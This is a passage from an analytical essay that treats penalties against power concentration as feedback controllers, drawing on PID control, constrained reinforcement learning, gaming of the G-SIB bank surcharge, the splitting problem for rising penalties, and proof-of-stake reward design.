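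A company or a politician, unlike an aircraft, may be able to work out where this point is. Suppose an actor has a lead of 10 and expects the maximum penalty to begin in a year. At the usual growth rate of 0.5, the lead will reach about 16.5 by then, and the penalty will erase it in another three and a half years. If the actor can raise its growth rate to 0.7 for that one year, the lead will reach 20.1, and the penalty can no longer stop it. The actor could borrow heavily, sell below cost or buy up rivals, and even large losses that year might be worth it. A capped penalty that is slow to start therefore gives an ambitious actor a reason to speed up its growth before the penalty begins.

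The enforcer can make this race harder to win by responding sooner or by raising the cap. It can also set the cap as a fraction of the leader's power instead of a fixed amount. If the maximum penalty is m times x, the lead changes at the rate (a − m)x once the cap binds, so there is no point of no return as long as m is greater than a. If m is smaller than a, a lead of any size will keep growing even under the maximum penalty. For fines on AI companies, m needs to be greater than a, and a later section compares the maximum fines with the companies' growth.

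### Responding to the present, the past and the trend

So far the penalty has depended on one reading of the lead. Engineers more often use a PID controller, which combines proportional, integral and derivative corrections.

Proportional correction responds to the current excess, so it leaves some excess in place when something keeps adding to it. Suppose the first actor has a standing advantage, such as a better harbour, that adds a constant one unit a year to its lead. With a = 0.5, k = 1 and no delay, the lead settles at 1/(k − a), or 2 units, where the penalty balances the push. Raising k to 2.5 reduces the lead to half a unit but also cuts the longest tolerable delay from 1.2 years to less than seven months.

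Integral correction removes this remainder by responding to the running total of past excess. As long as any excess remains, the total grows and the penalty grows with it. But the total is at its highest when the excess first returns to zero, so the penalty continues to reduce the actor's power and the actor ends up below the target, which is called overshoot. Integral correction is useful for reaching a target exactly, but *Classical Stability Margins by PID Control* (2023) finds that, for simple unstable systems, adding it does not increase the largest errors in strength or timing that a controller can be designed to withstand.

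Derivative correction responds to how fast the excess is changing, so it can act before an actor crosses a limit and ease off as the actor slows down. It needs accurate data. If each reading can be wrong by 5 units in either direction, two readings in a row may show a jump of 10 when nothing has changed.

Integral correction has another problem, called windup. Suppose the limit is 100 and an actor stays at 150 for ten years because even the maximum penalty doesn't move it. The running total of the excess climbs to 500. If the actor then drops to 90, the total falls by only 10 a year, and the enforcer goes on punishing a compliant actor for fifty years. Windup can also favour the actor. Ten years at 90 build up a credit of 100, which would let the actor stay at 110 for the next ten years without being penalised.

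The standard remedies stop the running total from drifting while the penalty is at its minimum or maximum. *SPPID* (Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues, 2026) feeds the penalty actually imposed back into the total. When the actor is comfortably within the limit and the penalty is zero, the total fades to zero instead of building up as credit. Baseball's reset after one season below the threshold is a cruder version of this.

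### Penalty weights that learn

AI researchers run into overshoot and windup when they train agents to stay within a limit. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If some behaviour is hazardous, the designer can count it separately as a cost and set a limit on the average cost. The agent is then trained to maximise

reward − λ × cost

where λ is the penalty weight. Since nobody knows the right weight in advance, the usual method adjusts it after each round of training:

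new λ = old λ + K × (measured cost − limit)

with λ never allowed below zero. If K is 0.01, the limit is 50 and the measured cost is 80, the weight rises by 0.3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price for breaking the limit, which rises while the agent is over budget and can fall once the agent is safely under it.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this way of adjusting the penalty weight as pure integral control. The weight is a running total of past breaches, so it peaks too late. In one of their training runs, cost and weight oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. They added a proportional term and a derivative term that responds only when the cost is rising.

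They tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots try to reach goals without touching hazards. The robots ranged from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. Under the usual method, the cost oscillated or overshot the limit in most of the tasks. The proportional term damped the oscillations while keeping the reward high, and the derivative term prevented overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit. A much larger K also removed the oscillations, but the weight then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. At the time, these were the best results on Safety Gym.

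These experiments penalize agents for touching hazards, not for gaining power, so they test how a penalty loop works, not whether it limits concentration of power. One finding still applies directly. Multiplying every reward by ten had the same effect as dividing all the controller's settings by ten, because a penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the reward. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the penalty to match the reward's influence on the agent. If an enforcer keeps its schedule of charges fixed while the rewards of power grow tenfold, it has in effect cut the penalty by 90%.

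Later results have been mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID weights and the usual method, even after a lot of tuning. On a task with a simulated car, the average cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without it, but the worst 1% of cases had costs of at least 83 with PID and 64 without it. *CSPO* (2026) notes that the extra terms give the designer more settings to choose.

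*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce the lag itself. Its controller estimates how much of the change in cost comes from causes other than the penalty weight, such as the agent's own learning, and compensates for it. The controller also sets the first target at the agent's current cost and tightens it gradually, to avoid a violent correction at the start.

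The comparison used two driving tasks and four learning algorithms. The largest improvement came on a task called CarPush, where one algorithm's agent broke the limit during 81% of training with the usual method, 70% with PID and 41% with the new controller. With the same algorithm on the other task, RacecarGoal, the figures were 75%, 73% and 71%. The new controller had the lowest rate in all eight combinations of task and algorithm, but the agent still spent between 29% and 71% of training over the limit. Trained agents did better. In a separate swimming task, one algorithm's violation rate fell from 38% with PID to 12% with the new controller.

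These loops become harder to tune when there is more than one limit. *LOCU* (2026) found that PID weights tracked several interacting limits steadily only within a narrow range of settings. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that giving every situation its own weight also makes the oscillations worse, and adds a further penalty term to steady them. A company that faces separate penalties for its market share, data and computing power has a similar problem, because lowering one of these may raise another.

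*Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that slow, regular changes in the environment can also make a penalty weight oscillate, much as well-timed pushes build up the motion of a swing. The agent stayed within its limit but earned less reward, and PID correction recovered only a fifth to a quarter of the lost reward.

### Actors who study the controller

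A powerful actor can read the law, watch the enforcer and plan around both. A steam engine cannot plan around its governor, and even the robots in Safety Gym cannot time their behaviour to the penalty weight, because they observe only the hazards, the goal and their own joints. A powerful actor can also change the feedback loop itself. Lobbying for lower charges reduces k, a long court case increases T, and a campaign for a cap on fines reduces M.

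Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a mild form of this. An institution punished misbehaviour more often when it saw more of it, but its information was out of date. All 240 agents in a run were of the same kind. They either followed fixed habits, misbehaved whenever the threat of punishment looked low, or learned from their own record of punishments.

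With no delay, the opportunists were stable in every run. With a delay of eight steps or more, 96% of their runs swung widely between misbehaviour and crackdown. Agents with fixed habits never did this. The learners did it less often than the opportunists, in 66% of runs with a delay of 20 steps, because they remembered earlier punishments, but they were often unstable even with no delay. Itkin also derives a critical delay, which shortens as the institution responds more sharply. Unlike power, misbehaviour in this model doesn't reinforce itself, and the swings stay bounded, so the simulation is evidence about evasion more than about accumulation of power.

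Foresight can also help the enforcer. Baseball's luxury tax, for example, can restrain clubs before they pay it. If an actor believes the penalty is coming and cannot outrun it, the effective delay may be close to zero, so a credible schedule announced in advance could work even where the equation, taken literally, implies it would fail. But an actor who can outrun the penalty also learns from the announcement how much time is left.

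The feedback is also vulnerable to measurement errors. The gain has to be above a but below a ceiling set by the delay. With a = 0.5, the workable range is from 0.5 to about 1.27 if the delay is one year, and only from 0.5 to 0.75 if it is 18 months. With the 18-month delay, an enforcer who chooses a gain of 0.6 will succeed if the estimate of a is right but fail if a is actually 0.65. If some power is hidden and the enforcer can see only half of the lead, a gain of 0.9 works like one of 0.45, which is below a and therefore too weak however short the delay is.

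Engineers have much better information than enforcers and still leave wide margins. The X-29's computers read its sensors 80 times a second. The aircraft's deviations grew at up to 6 per second, and its controls could respond reliably at frequencies up to about 40 radians per second. That ratio of less than seven was too low for any of the design teams to meet the normal safety margins, and the aircraft flew only under a special exemption. Stein recommends a ratio of at least ten. If this rule is applied loosely to power that grows at 0.5 a year, the enforcer would need to respond within about ten weeks, although the equation allows up to two years.

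Few social statistics come out that often. Li and colleagues fitted their wealth model to rounds of the US Survey of Consumer Finances that were three years apart. A penalty based on those rounds would sometimes rely on data almost three years old, and calculating the charge would add to the delay.

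## Measuring power, and how the measure is gamed

Even an enforcer with daily data can penalise only what the data cover. Most enforcers measure what actors own or do, such as wealth, payroll, market share or votes, because these leave records. Influence over other people and the ability to reach many goals leave fewer records. AI researchers have proposed more direct measures, such as attainable utility, which estimates how well an agent could achieve a range of goals, and similar measures for people. A penalty also gives the actor a reason to make the data misleading.

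### Shares of a market and shares of a vote

The usual measure of concentration in a market is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. It is the same quantity as H in the share model above, but competition authorities usually calculate it in percentages, so a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Take two markets with four firms each:

| | Market 1 | Market 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% |
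| Sum of squares | 4 × 625 | 4,900 + 3 × 100 |
| Herfindahl index | 2,500 | 5,200 |

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index value, which is 4 in the first market and about 1.9 in the second. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Squaring the market shares gives most of the weight to the largest firm. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026. That share alone contributes 6,889 points. The index would be 7,178 if a single rival sold all the other chips, and about 6,889 if thousands of tiny firms did.

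The result also depends on where the enforcer draws the boundary of the market. If the leader in Market 2 persuades the enforcer that the relevant market is twice as large, its share falls from 70% to 35% and its contribution to the index falls from 4,900 points to 1,225, even though it has lost no customers.

Market share is at least roughly related to power over a market, but a voter's share of the votes can differ completely from their power over the outcome. The Banzhaf index measures a voter's power by how often that voter is critical, meaning that a group with enough votes to win would lose if the voter left. Each voter's index is the number of winning groups in which they are critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all voters.

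Suppose parties A, B and C hold 49, 49 and 2 of the 100 seats in a parliament, and a law needs 51 votes:

| Winning group | Votes | Critical parties |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 98 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| B and C | 51 | B, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | none |

Each party is critical twice, so each has a third of the voting power, although C has only 2% of the seats. Suppose A gains two seats, one from each of the others. With 51 seats, A can pass any law alone. It is critical in every winning group and the other two parties are never critical, so its share of the voting power rises from a third to 100%. The Herfindahl index of the seats rises only from 4,806 to 4,906, so a penalty based on seats would barely change.

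The Banzhaf index has its own weakness because it counts every possible group equally, including groups that would never form. If A and B refuse ever to vote together, the only winning groups left are A with C and B with C. C, the smallest party, is critical in both, so it has half the power and A and B have a quarter each. An enforcer would therefore need to know which parties are willing to cooperate, and parties can easily hide that.

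### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. Goodhart's law implies that when a penalty loop penalizes actors for a high power reading, they lower the reading instead of their power, because they want power more than almost anything else they could give up.

Suppose an actor can lower the reading of its power by giving up r units of real power, at a loss of 2.5r², or by making cosmetic changes worth g units, at a loss of 0.5g². If the penalty is 10 per unit, the actor pursues each option until the loss from one more unit would equal the penalty avoided. It gives up 2 units of real power and makes 10 units of cosmetic changes. The reading falls by 12, so an enforcer who looks only at the reading will think the penalty six times as effective as it is. Doubling the penalty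 doubles both responses, so real power still accounts for only a sixth of the fall.

In that case the cosmetic changes misled the enforcer but did not protect any power, because the actor would have given up the same 2 units without them. Cosmetic changes do more harm when the charge applies only above a threshold. Suppose the actor can escape a charge of 100 by lowering its reading by 6 units. Without cosmetic changes, it would give up 6 units of power and lose 90 by doing so. With them, it gives up 1 unit of power, makes up the other 5 cosmetically, and loses only 15, so the real reduction in power is five-sixths smaller.

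The cheapest cosmetic change is often a temporary reduction. If the enforcer measures on a known date, the actor can shrink just before it and grow back afterwards, losing a few days' business.

Concealment keeps the power in place and removes it from the records, for example by holding assets through relatives, shell companies or long chains of ownership. It is usually illegal, so the enforcer can deter it with a fine, but the fine has to be large when detection is unlikely. An actor who saves €10 million by hiding assets, with a 5% chance of getting caught, comes out ahead on average unless the fine exceeds €200 million. (Splitting holdings among several nominal owners can be perfectly legal.)

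Conversion is harder to deal with because the actor really gives up the power that the enforcer measures, but gets another kind in exchange. Suppose a family with €2 billion pays a yearly tax of 3% on wealth above €1 billion. It spends €50 million on a political campaign against the tax. Its wealth falls, so its tax bill drops from €30 million to €28.5 million, and an honest auditor finds nothing wrong. If the campaign succeeds, the family recovers the €50 million in less than two years.

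Stead and Hobbs distinguish economic, political, military, technological and epistemic power (control over what people know and believe). They warn that a company controlling AI infrastructure that governments depend on could use that position to resist regulation and influence political outcomes. A penalty on the company's revenue would not account for that influence.

### The surcharge on the largest banks

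Bank regulation provides one of the best-documented cases of gaming a penalty on size. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, decided that the banks whose failure would do the most damage should have more capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The Committee calls these banks global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), and the extra capital is a surcharge that rises with their importance.

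The power in question is influence over what others get, since a failing G-SIB can take other banks and their customers down with it. Nobody can observe that directly before a failure, so regulators estimate it from each bank's share of global banking activity. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, list the 13 indicators, which fall into five categories worth 20% each:

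| Category | Indicators and their weights |
|---|---|
| Size | total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-border activity | claims (10%), liabilities (10%) |
| Interconnectedness | assets within the financial system, liabilities within it, securities outstanding (6.67% each) |
| Services that are hard to replace | assets held for clients, payments (6.67% each); underwriting, trading volume (3.33% each) |
| Complexity | over-the-counter derivatives, assets without observable prices, securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) |

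For each indicator, regulators calculate a bank's share of the total for a sample of about 75 of the world's largest banks. They express it in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, and take the weighted average. A bank with 3% of everything would score 300. The score determines the surcharge:

| Score | Surcharge, as % of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| below 130 | none |
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
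| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets with the riskier ones counted more heavily. A bank with €1 trillion of them needs another €5 billion of capital if its score rises from 229 to 230.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, publishes the list each November. *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026) reports that the 2026 list has 29 banks. JPMorgan is the only one at 2.5%, and none is higher. BNP Paribas moved up to 2%, and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down to 1%. The Federal Reserve sets a separate and usually stricter version for American banks.

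The feedback is slow. The Basel Committee based its 2025 assessment on figures from the end of 2024. If its 2026 assessment used figures from the end of 2025, the new surcharges will take effect on 1 January 2028, two years after the measurements.

Banks could also easily tell when they would be measured, because most of the data described a single day, the last of the bank's financial year. Suppose a bank is heading for a score of 235, of which about 33 points come from its 5% share of all over-the-counter derivatives (contracts that two parties agree directly instead of trading on an exchange). If it cuts these derivatives by 19% in late December while other banks change nothing, its score drops to 229, and it can rebuild the business in January.

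### The evidence from year-ends

Banks do shrink at year-end, and much of the evidence comes from repos, which are short-term loans secured by securities. Naylor and colleagues cite a study by Bassi and others, in which repo volumes at EU banks fell by about 12.5% at the end of a quarter and by 25% at the end of a year. They also cite Garcia and others, who recalculated the scores of EU banks with data from neighbouring quarters. Between 2014 and 2020, up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements than they would have had under the recalculated scores, and three of them avoided the G-SIB list.

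Regulators call this window dressing, but a fall in December does not prove that banks were responding to the surcharge. Business slows over the holidays. Bank levies, stress tests and annual accounts also use year-end figures, so banks have other reasons to look small at year-end. Comparing G-SIBs with smaller banks does not isolate the surcharge's effect, because the two groups also do different business and face other rules that differ.

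Naylor and colleagues used the thresholds to separate these causes. A bank just below a threshold can save a lot of capital by shrinking in December, while a bank in the middle of a bucket saves nothing. The study therefore compared banks close to a threshold with banks further away, before and after the surcharge began to apply in 2016 (a difference-in-differences design). If the holidays or the annual accounts explained the falls, no new gap should appear between the two groups after that year.

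The quarterly data covered 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from early 2010 to mid-2022. Together these banks held about 97% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives. The researchers measured window dressing by adding the fall from the third quarter to the fourth and the rebound in the next quarter, then dividing by the average of the two neighbouring quarters. A bank with 100 in September, 90 in December and 100 in March would score 20%, twice the actual fall. They also allowed for differences in size, business model, capital and location.

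Before 2016 the two groups behaved much alike, but afterwards the banks close to a threshold cut their derivatives significantly more. Naylor and colleagues attribute half of the year-end contraction to the surcharge, a fall of about €30 trillion each year-end, or roughly 5% of the global total. A policy brief on the same research, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), gives a range of 3% to 5%. The €30 trillion is the face value of the contracts, not the amount the banks could lose. The results for repos pointed the same way but were less robust.

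Two details in the derivatives data support this explanation. Banks that expected to end up just below a threshold cut the most, while those just above it cut less. Naylor and colleagues suggest that the banks just above expected supervisors, who can override the formula, to put them back in the higher bucket anyway. Banks that already faced a higher national surcharge, and so had nothing to gain from a lower global score, also tended to cut less.

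Bassi and others found a similar pattern in daily repo data. In the last four days of the year, G-SIBs close to a threshold reduced the repos that appeared on their balance sheets and kept the ones that did not. G-SIBs further from a threshold kept both kinds. This behaviour is very specific, but each group had only three banks.

The banking industry disputes the evidence of window dressing. The Financial Services Forum's *GSIB scores and window dressing* argues that American data for 2018 to 2023 do not clearly show systematic window dressing by its members, the largest US banks. Three trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, told the Basel Committee that its proposals lacked robust evidence. The industry's objection is reasonable against studies that only compare December with other months, since a holiday lull could explain a December drop, but it is weaker against the comparison by distance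 from a threshold, because a lull should not affect banks just below a threshold the most.

The study relies on confidential data that most outsiders cannot check. Its figures for euro-area banks start in 2014, so they cover only two year-ends before the surcharge applied. Banks may also have started window dressing before 2016, because the readings that determine the surcharge are taken long before it applies. If so, the study would underestimate the effect.

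Window dressing also moves the burden onto other banks. Because a bank's score is a share of the total, no score would change if every bank cut its derivatives by the same percentage. But banks that mainly trade in capital markets can shrink in a few days, while banks that mainly lend to households cannot. When the trading banks cut back, the lenders' shares rise, and regulators overestimate the lenders' importance.

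The surcharge seems to have produced some real reductions too. Favara, Ivanov and Rezende (2021), in *GSIB surcharges and bank lending*, found that higher surcharges led the largest American banks to lend less to companies than other banks did. The companies borrowed from other banks instead, so their total borrowing did not fall noticeably. This is close to the ideal result for a penalty against concentration. A bank's published score alone does not show whether such a shift happened. MUFG's move down the list could reflect a real reduction, a temporary one timed for the December measurement, or faster growth at other banks.

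### The regulators' reply

In March 2024 the Basel Committee (2024) proposed calculating scores from average values over the year instead of year-end values. Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee consultative document G-SIBs revised assessment framework* (2024) explains that the Committee saw advantages in averaging daily figures because this would remove any incentive for window dressing. The Committee also asked whether to apply the change to fewer banks to limit reporting work.

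Some earlier evidence suggested that averaging helps. A separate rule, the leverage ratio, limits how much a bank can borrow relative to its capital. European banks could calculate it from their positions on the last day of the quarter, while banks in some other countries had to average their daily positions. Naylor and colleagues cite research by Aldasoro and others that found the European banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than the others.

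The reform took more than two and a half years. On 16 October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments against window dressing, along with a new consultation on how it assesses G-SIBs. This followed a decision in March to review the method's governance and transparency (BIS, *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III*, 2026). One possible change would raise the threshold for bank size above which banks must report their data from €200 billion to €350 billion. That could spare 24 banks from reporting (Walker, *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, 2026).

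The Committee's published decisions have no legal force, so they bind banks only when each country writes them into its own rules. The final amendments came ten years after the surcharge began to apply.

### What better measurement costs

Averaging daily readings over the year makes a temporary reduction almost useless. If a bank cuts an activity by 20% for the last four days of the year, a year-end reading falls by 20%, but the daily average falls by only about 0.2%. With an average of four quarter-end readings, the bank could make the same brief cut each quarter and still lower the result by 20%.

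Daily averages require someone to collect and check daily data. They also add delay, because when power grows steadily, its average over the past year is about what it was six months ago. At the growth rate of 0.5 a year used in the previous section, the average is about 21% below the current level. With a gain of 1, the feedback loop in that section could tolerate a delay of only 1.2 years, and averaging would use up about two-fifths of that.

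Averaging may also leave banks' customers worse off. *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price*, an article on the financial news site Risk.net, suggests that it could calm repo markets at year-end but reduce the business banks can take on. A bank that no longer benefits from shrinking for four days may decide to stay smaller all year. This would hurt borrowers and traders, but it is also the real reduction that the surcharge was supposed to encourage.

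Measuring on unannounced days would achieve much the same with fewer readings. If regulators picked one day at random after the year had ended, a four-day cut would have about a 1% chance of covering it. The drawback is that a bank whose score moves between 210 and 250 during the year would land in a higher or lower bucket depending on the day picked. Picking ten or twenty days would reduce the role of chance, but the bank would still have to keep reliable records for every day, because any of them might count. The regulators would also have to keep their choice secret or make it by a lottery nobody could predict.

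Using several indicators makes it harder to lower a score by changing one activity. A bank with 1% of all over-the-counter derivatives could leave that market and lower its score by less than 7 points. But the enforcer has to choose the weights, and actors will look for the indicator that is easiest to change. Derivatives count for only 6.67% of the score, yet banks cut them by trillions. The low weight may even have made the disruption worse, because a bank has to give up 15 basis points of market share to lower its score by one point.

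Supervisors can also overrule the formula when a bank's figures look suspicious. Mondo Visione, a financial information service, published a summary of research on EU banks that recommends using both averages and supervisory judgement. Judgement can catch tricks that nobody anticipated when writing the formula. But banks can try to persuade supervisors, and a supervisor who moves a bank into a higher bucket has to defend a decision worth billions.

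These methods don't deal with conversion unless the enforcer also measures the kind of power the actor acquires. None of the 13 bank indicators covers political influence, and banks have used their influence to oppose the rules themselves. In 2023 American regulators proposed raising the largest banks' capital requirements by up to 20%. Mondaq's *Capital Recalibration* recounts that they paused the plan after strong opposition from the industry. In March 2026 they proposed lowering the requirements instead. The law firm Jones Day, in *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026), puts the reduction at about 4.8%, or $42 billion, once related changes are included. Lobbying may not be the only reason for the reversal.

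The banks also pressed the Federal Reserve to adjust the surcharge formula so that they would look smaller relative to the whole economy, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), a Hungarian news report. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that by 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve was preparing to complete both sets of rules. Such a change would lower a bank's reading every day of the year, so averaging the readings would not correct for it.

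## The shape of the penalty, and the problem of splitting

Power here means control of resources, measured by an actor's share of the total. Even if nobody can fake that measurement, an enforcer still has to decide how the penalty should rise with it. This schedule determines whether the penalty narrows the gap between actors, and whether an actor can reduce its total penalty by posing as several smaller ones. The schedules that narrow the gap also reward this kind of splitting.

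### Four ways to charge the same amount

Suppose three actors hold 50, 30 and 20 units, and an enforcer takes 15 units from them in total and destroys them. The enforcer could divide the bill in at least four ways:

| Schedule | Charges | Shares afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: 5 units each | 5, 5, 5 | 52.9%, 29.4%, 17.6% |
| Proportional: 15% of holdings | 7.5, 4.5, 3 | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| Stepped: 37.5% of anything above 20 units | 11.3, 3.8, 0 | 45.6%, 30.9%, 23.5% |
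| Rising rate: in proportion to the square of holdings | 9.9, 3.6, 1.6 | 47.2%, 31.1%, 21.7% |

A flat charge, such as a licence fee, makes concentration worse, because it takes a quarter of the smallest actor's holdings and only a tenth of the largest's. A proportional charge leaves the shares unchanged. Only the last two schedules narrow the gap.

If P(s) is the penalty on an actor with share s, the actor keeps a fraction 1 − P(s)/s of what it had. A larger actor therefore shrinks relative to a smaller one only if its average rate, P(s)/s, is higher.

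Some stepped schedules apply each rate only to the amount above a threshold, as baseball's luxury tax does with payroll. Others apply the new rate to the whole amount, as the surcharge on the largest banks does with risk-weighted assets. In both kinds, the rate stops rising after the last step. Two actors far above that step face almost the same average rate, so the charge is close to proportional between them and hardly changes their relative positions.

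### How splitting defeats a rising rate

Let P(0) = 0, so that an actor with nothing pays nothing. If an actor divides its share s equally among n identities, each identity owes P(s/n) and the total bill is

n × P(s/n)

If P(s) = s², an actor that splits its share s equally among n names incurs a total penalty of s²/n. An actor with a 30% share incurs a penalty of 0.09 under one name. Under ten names, the total is 10 × 0.03², or 0.009, and the actor still controls 30%.

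A cleverer formula would not help. If the average rate rises with size, each small identity pays a lower average rate than the whole:

P(s/n) / (s/n) < P(s) / s

Multiplying both sides by s gives n × P(s/n) < P(s), so splitting always saves money. This saving comes from the same property that narrows shares.

A schedule whose average rate falls with size has the opposite problem, since two actors can save by merging. To reward neither, the charge on two holdings together must always equal the sum of the charges on each, and the only schedule that achieves this is a fixed percentage. (Economists have studied the merging side too. Ju and Moreno-Ternero, in *Progressive and merging-proof taxation*, show that under standard conditions progressive taxes never reward merging.)

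Identities usually cost something to maintain, which limits splitting but doesn't preserve the rising rate. Suppose each identity costs f. The total bill is then s²/n + nf, which is lowest when n = s/√f. If f is 0.0001, an actor with 30% does best with 30 identities and pays 0.006 in all, while an actor with 10% does best with 10 and pays 0.002. Both pay 2% of what they hold, as does everyone else with more than 1% of the total, so the rate that the enforcer meant to rise with holdings is flat above that point.

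Equal rebates, like those added to the yard-sale model, increase the gain from splitting. Among 100 people with an average wealth of 1, a 2% tax with equal rebates costs the richest person, who has 10, a net 0.18. If that person registers as 20 people, the pool is divided into 119 rebates of about 0.017 each. The person still pays 0.2 in tax but collects 20 rebates totaling 0.34, for a profit of about 0.14.

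A rising penalty therefore works only if the enforcer knows who is behind each identity, or has some signal that can substitute for that knowledge. A tax office can demand names and prosecute people who lie. Identity is much harder to establish for shell companies, online accounts or the subagents an AI agent can build.

### Staking, and rewards that compound

Blockchains are a good test case because most of them let anyone join under any number of names. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement with no central operator. The computers need a way to choose who adds the next batch of transactions, called a block, and earns the reward for it. One vote per computer would not work, because one person could run thousands. Bitcoin makes participants, called miners, compete with computing power. In a proof-of-stake network, participants put up the network's own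 coins as a deposit, or stake, and someone with 30% of the stake has a 30% chance of being chosen next.

Both methods pay in proportion to resources, for good reason. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) showed that, for miners who care only about their average reward, the proportional rule is the only way to divide a reward that treats all names alike, pays out the full amount, and never makes it profitable to split or merge.

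Their two counterexamples show what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose a network pays by the square root of computing power, and two miners have 64 and 36 units. The larger gets 57% of the reward instead of 64%, but it can raise its share to 73% by splitting into four miners of 16 units each. Paying by the square rewards merging instead. With miners of 40, 30 and 30 units, the two smaller ones together get 53% of the reward if they stay separate and 69% if they merge.

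*Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* (Kwon, Liu and colleagues, 2019) showed that a network could spread power evenly if one owner paid more to run several nodes (participating computers) than several owners paid to run one each. Ordinary running costs don't create this difference, because honest small operators pay them too. Without the extra cost, the chance of a roughly even spread is close to zero when participants start out very unequal, as they do in practice. In Bitcoin, a miner at the 15th percentile had less than 0.0015% of the largest miner's computing power. Kwon and colleagues knew of no way to impose the extra cost without a trusted party who checks identities.

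A proportional reward does not raise anyone's share on average, but it can still concentrate power through luck. If the winner adds the reward to its stake, it has a better chance next time. Fanti, Kogan and colleagues (2018), in *Compounding of Wealth in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies*, analysed this as an urn process of the kind described earlier, with an exponent of exactly 1. Let an owner have a fraction v of a total stake S, and let the next reward be r. The owner's average share after one block is

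v × (vS + r)/(S + r) + (1 − v) × vS/(S + r) = v

The average share stays the same while individual outcomes spread out, so Fanti and colleagues measure fairness by the variance of the final share. They divide the variance by its largest possible value, v(1 − v), to get a number between 0 and 1. They call this number equitability, and lower is better.

As an example, they imagine Bitcoin as a proof-of-stake network that starts with 50 coins and pays 50 more for every block. After 1,000 blocks the measure is 0.5. An owner who began with a third of the stake would typically end up about 33 percentage points above or below that share, and could easily hold almost all of the stake or almost none.

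The problem comes from the first few rewards, which are so large compared with the stake at that point that the first one doubles it. Fanti and colleagues propose geometric rewards, which increase the total stake by the same percentage with every block. In the example, the first block would pay about a third of a coin and the last about 345, for the same total of 50,000 coins. The measure falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the typical deviation falls from 33 points to about 10.

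They also prove that no other way of timing the same total reward is more equitable. If block n multiplies the total stake by g(n), the measure equals

1 − [(2g(1) − 1) × (2g(2) − 1) × …] / G²

where G is the overall growth, the product of all the g's. Because the total reward is fixed, so is G, and the best schedule is the one that makes the product in brackets as large as possible. Take just two blocks with growth factors g and h. Then

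(2g − 1)(2h − 1) = 4gh − 2(g + h) + 1

Since gh is fixed, this is largest when g + h is smallest, which happens when g and h are equal. If the stake has to quadruple over two blocks, doubling it in each block gives a measure of 0.44, while quadrupling it in one block gives 0.56. Evening out any two unequal factors improves a schedule, so the best schedule multiplies the stake by the same factor in every block.

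Geometric rewards reduce the effect of luck, but they take nothing from an owner who is already far ahead. The same is true of the later scheme in *A Novel Approach to Alleviate Wealth Compounding in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies* (Naderi, Shariatpanahi and Bahrak, 2022), which also pays owners who did not win the block, in proportion to their initial stake. Under it, the variance eventually falls to zero, and everyone ends up with the share they started with.

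The proof also assumes everyone follows the rules. A strategic owner can withhold blocks and release them later to displace other people's. Fanti and colleagues simulated a well-connected attacker with a third of the stake. As rewards grew relative to the initial stake, the attacker's average final share approached 100%, and the choice between constant and geometric rewards made no visible difference. They write that geometric rewards "alone do not protect against strategic players".

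A large initial stake helps more. Under constant rewards, if the total paid out is a tenth of the initial stake, an attacker who starts with a third can reach at most about 37% on average.

Honest owners also have a reason to pool their stakes, because pooling reduces the effect of luck on their share. By Fanti and colleagues' formula, an owner with 1% of the stake who joins a pool with 20% reduces the variance of their own share by a factor of about 25. But the pool's operator then controls the stake of everyone who joined.

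### What happened when Cardano capped its pools

Cardano, another proof-of-stake network, tried to keep such pools small. Owners of its coin, ADA, can delegate stake to a pool operator, and a pool's reward stops rising once its stake reaches a cap. Input Output's *Where stake concentrates across the pool population* puts the cap at 77 million ADA. The cap works like a steep penalty on size, but an operator can avoid it by opening a second pool. To discourage this, Cardano pays a bonus to pools whose operators commit, or pledge, a lot of their own coins. An operator who spreads the same coins over several pools has less to pledge in each.

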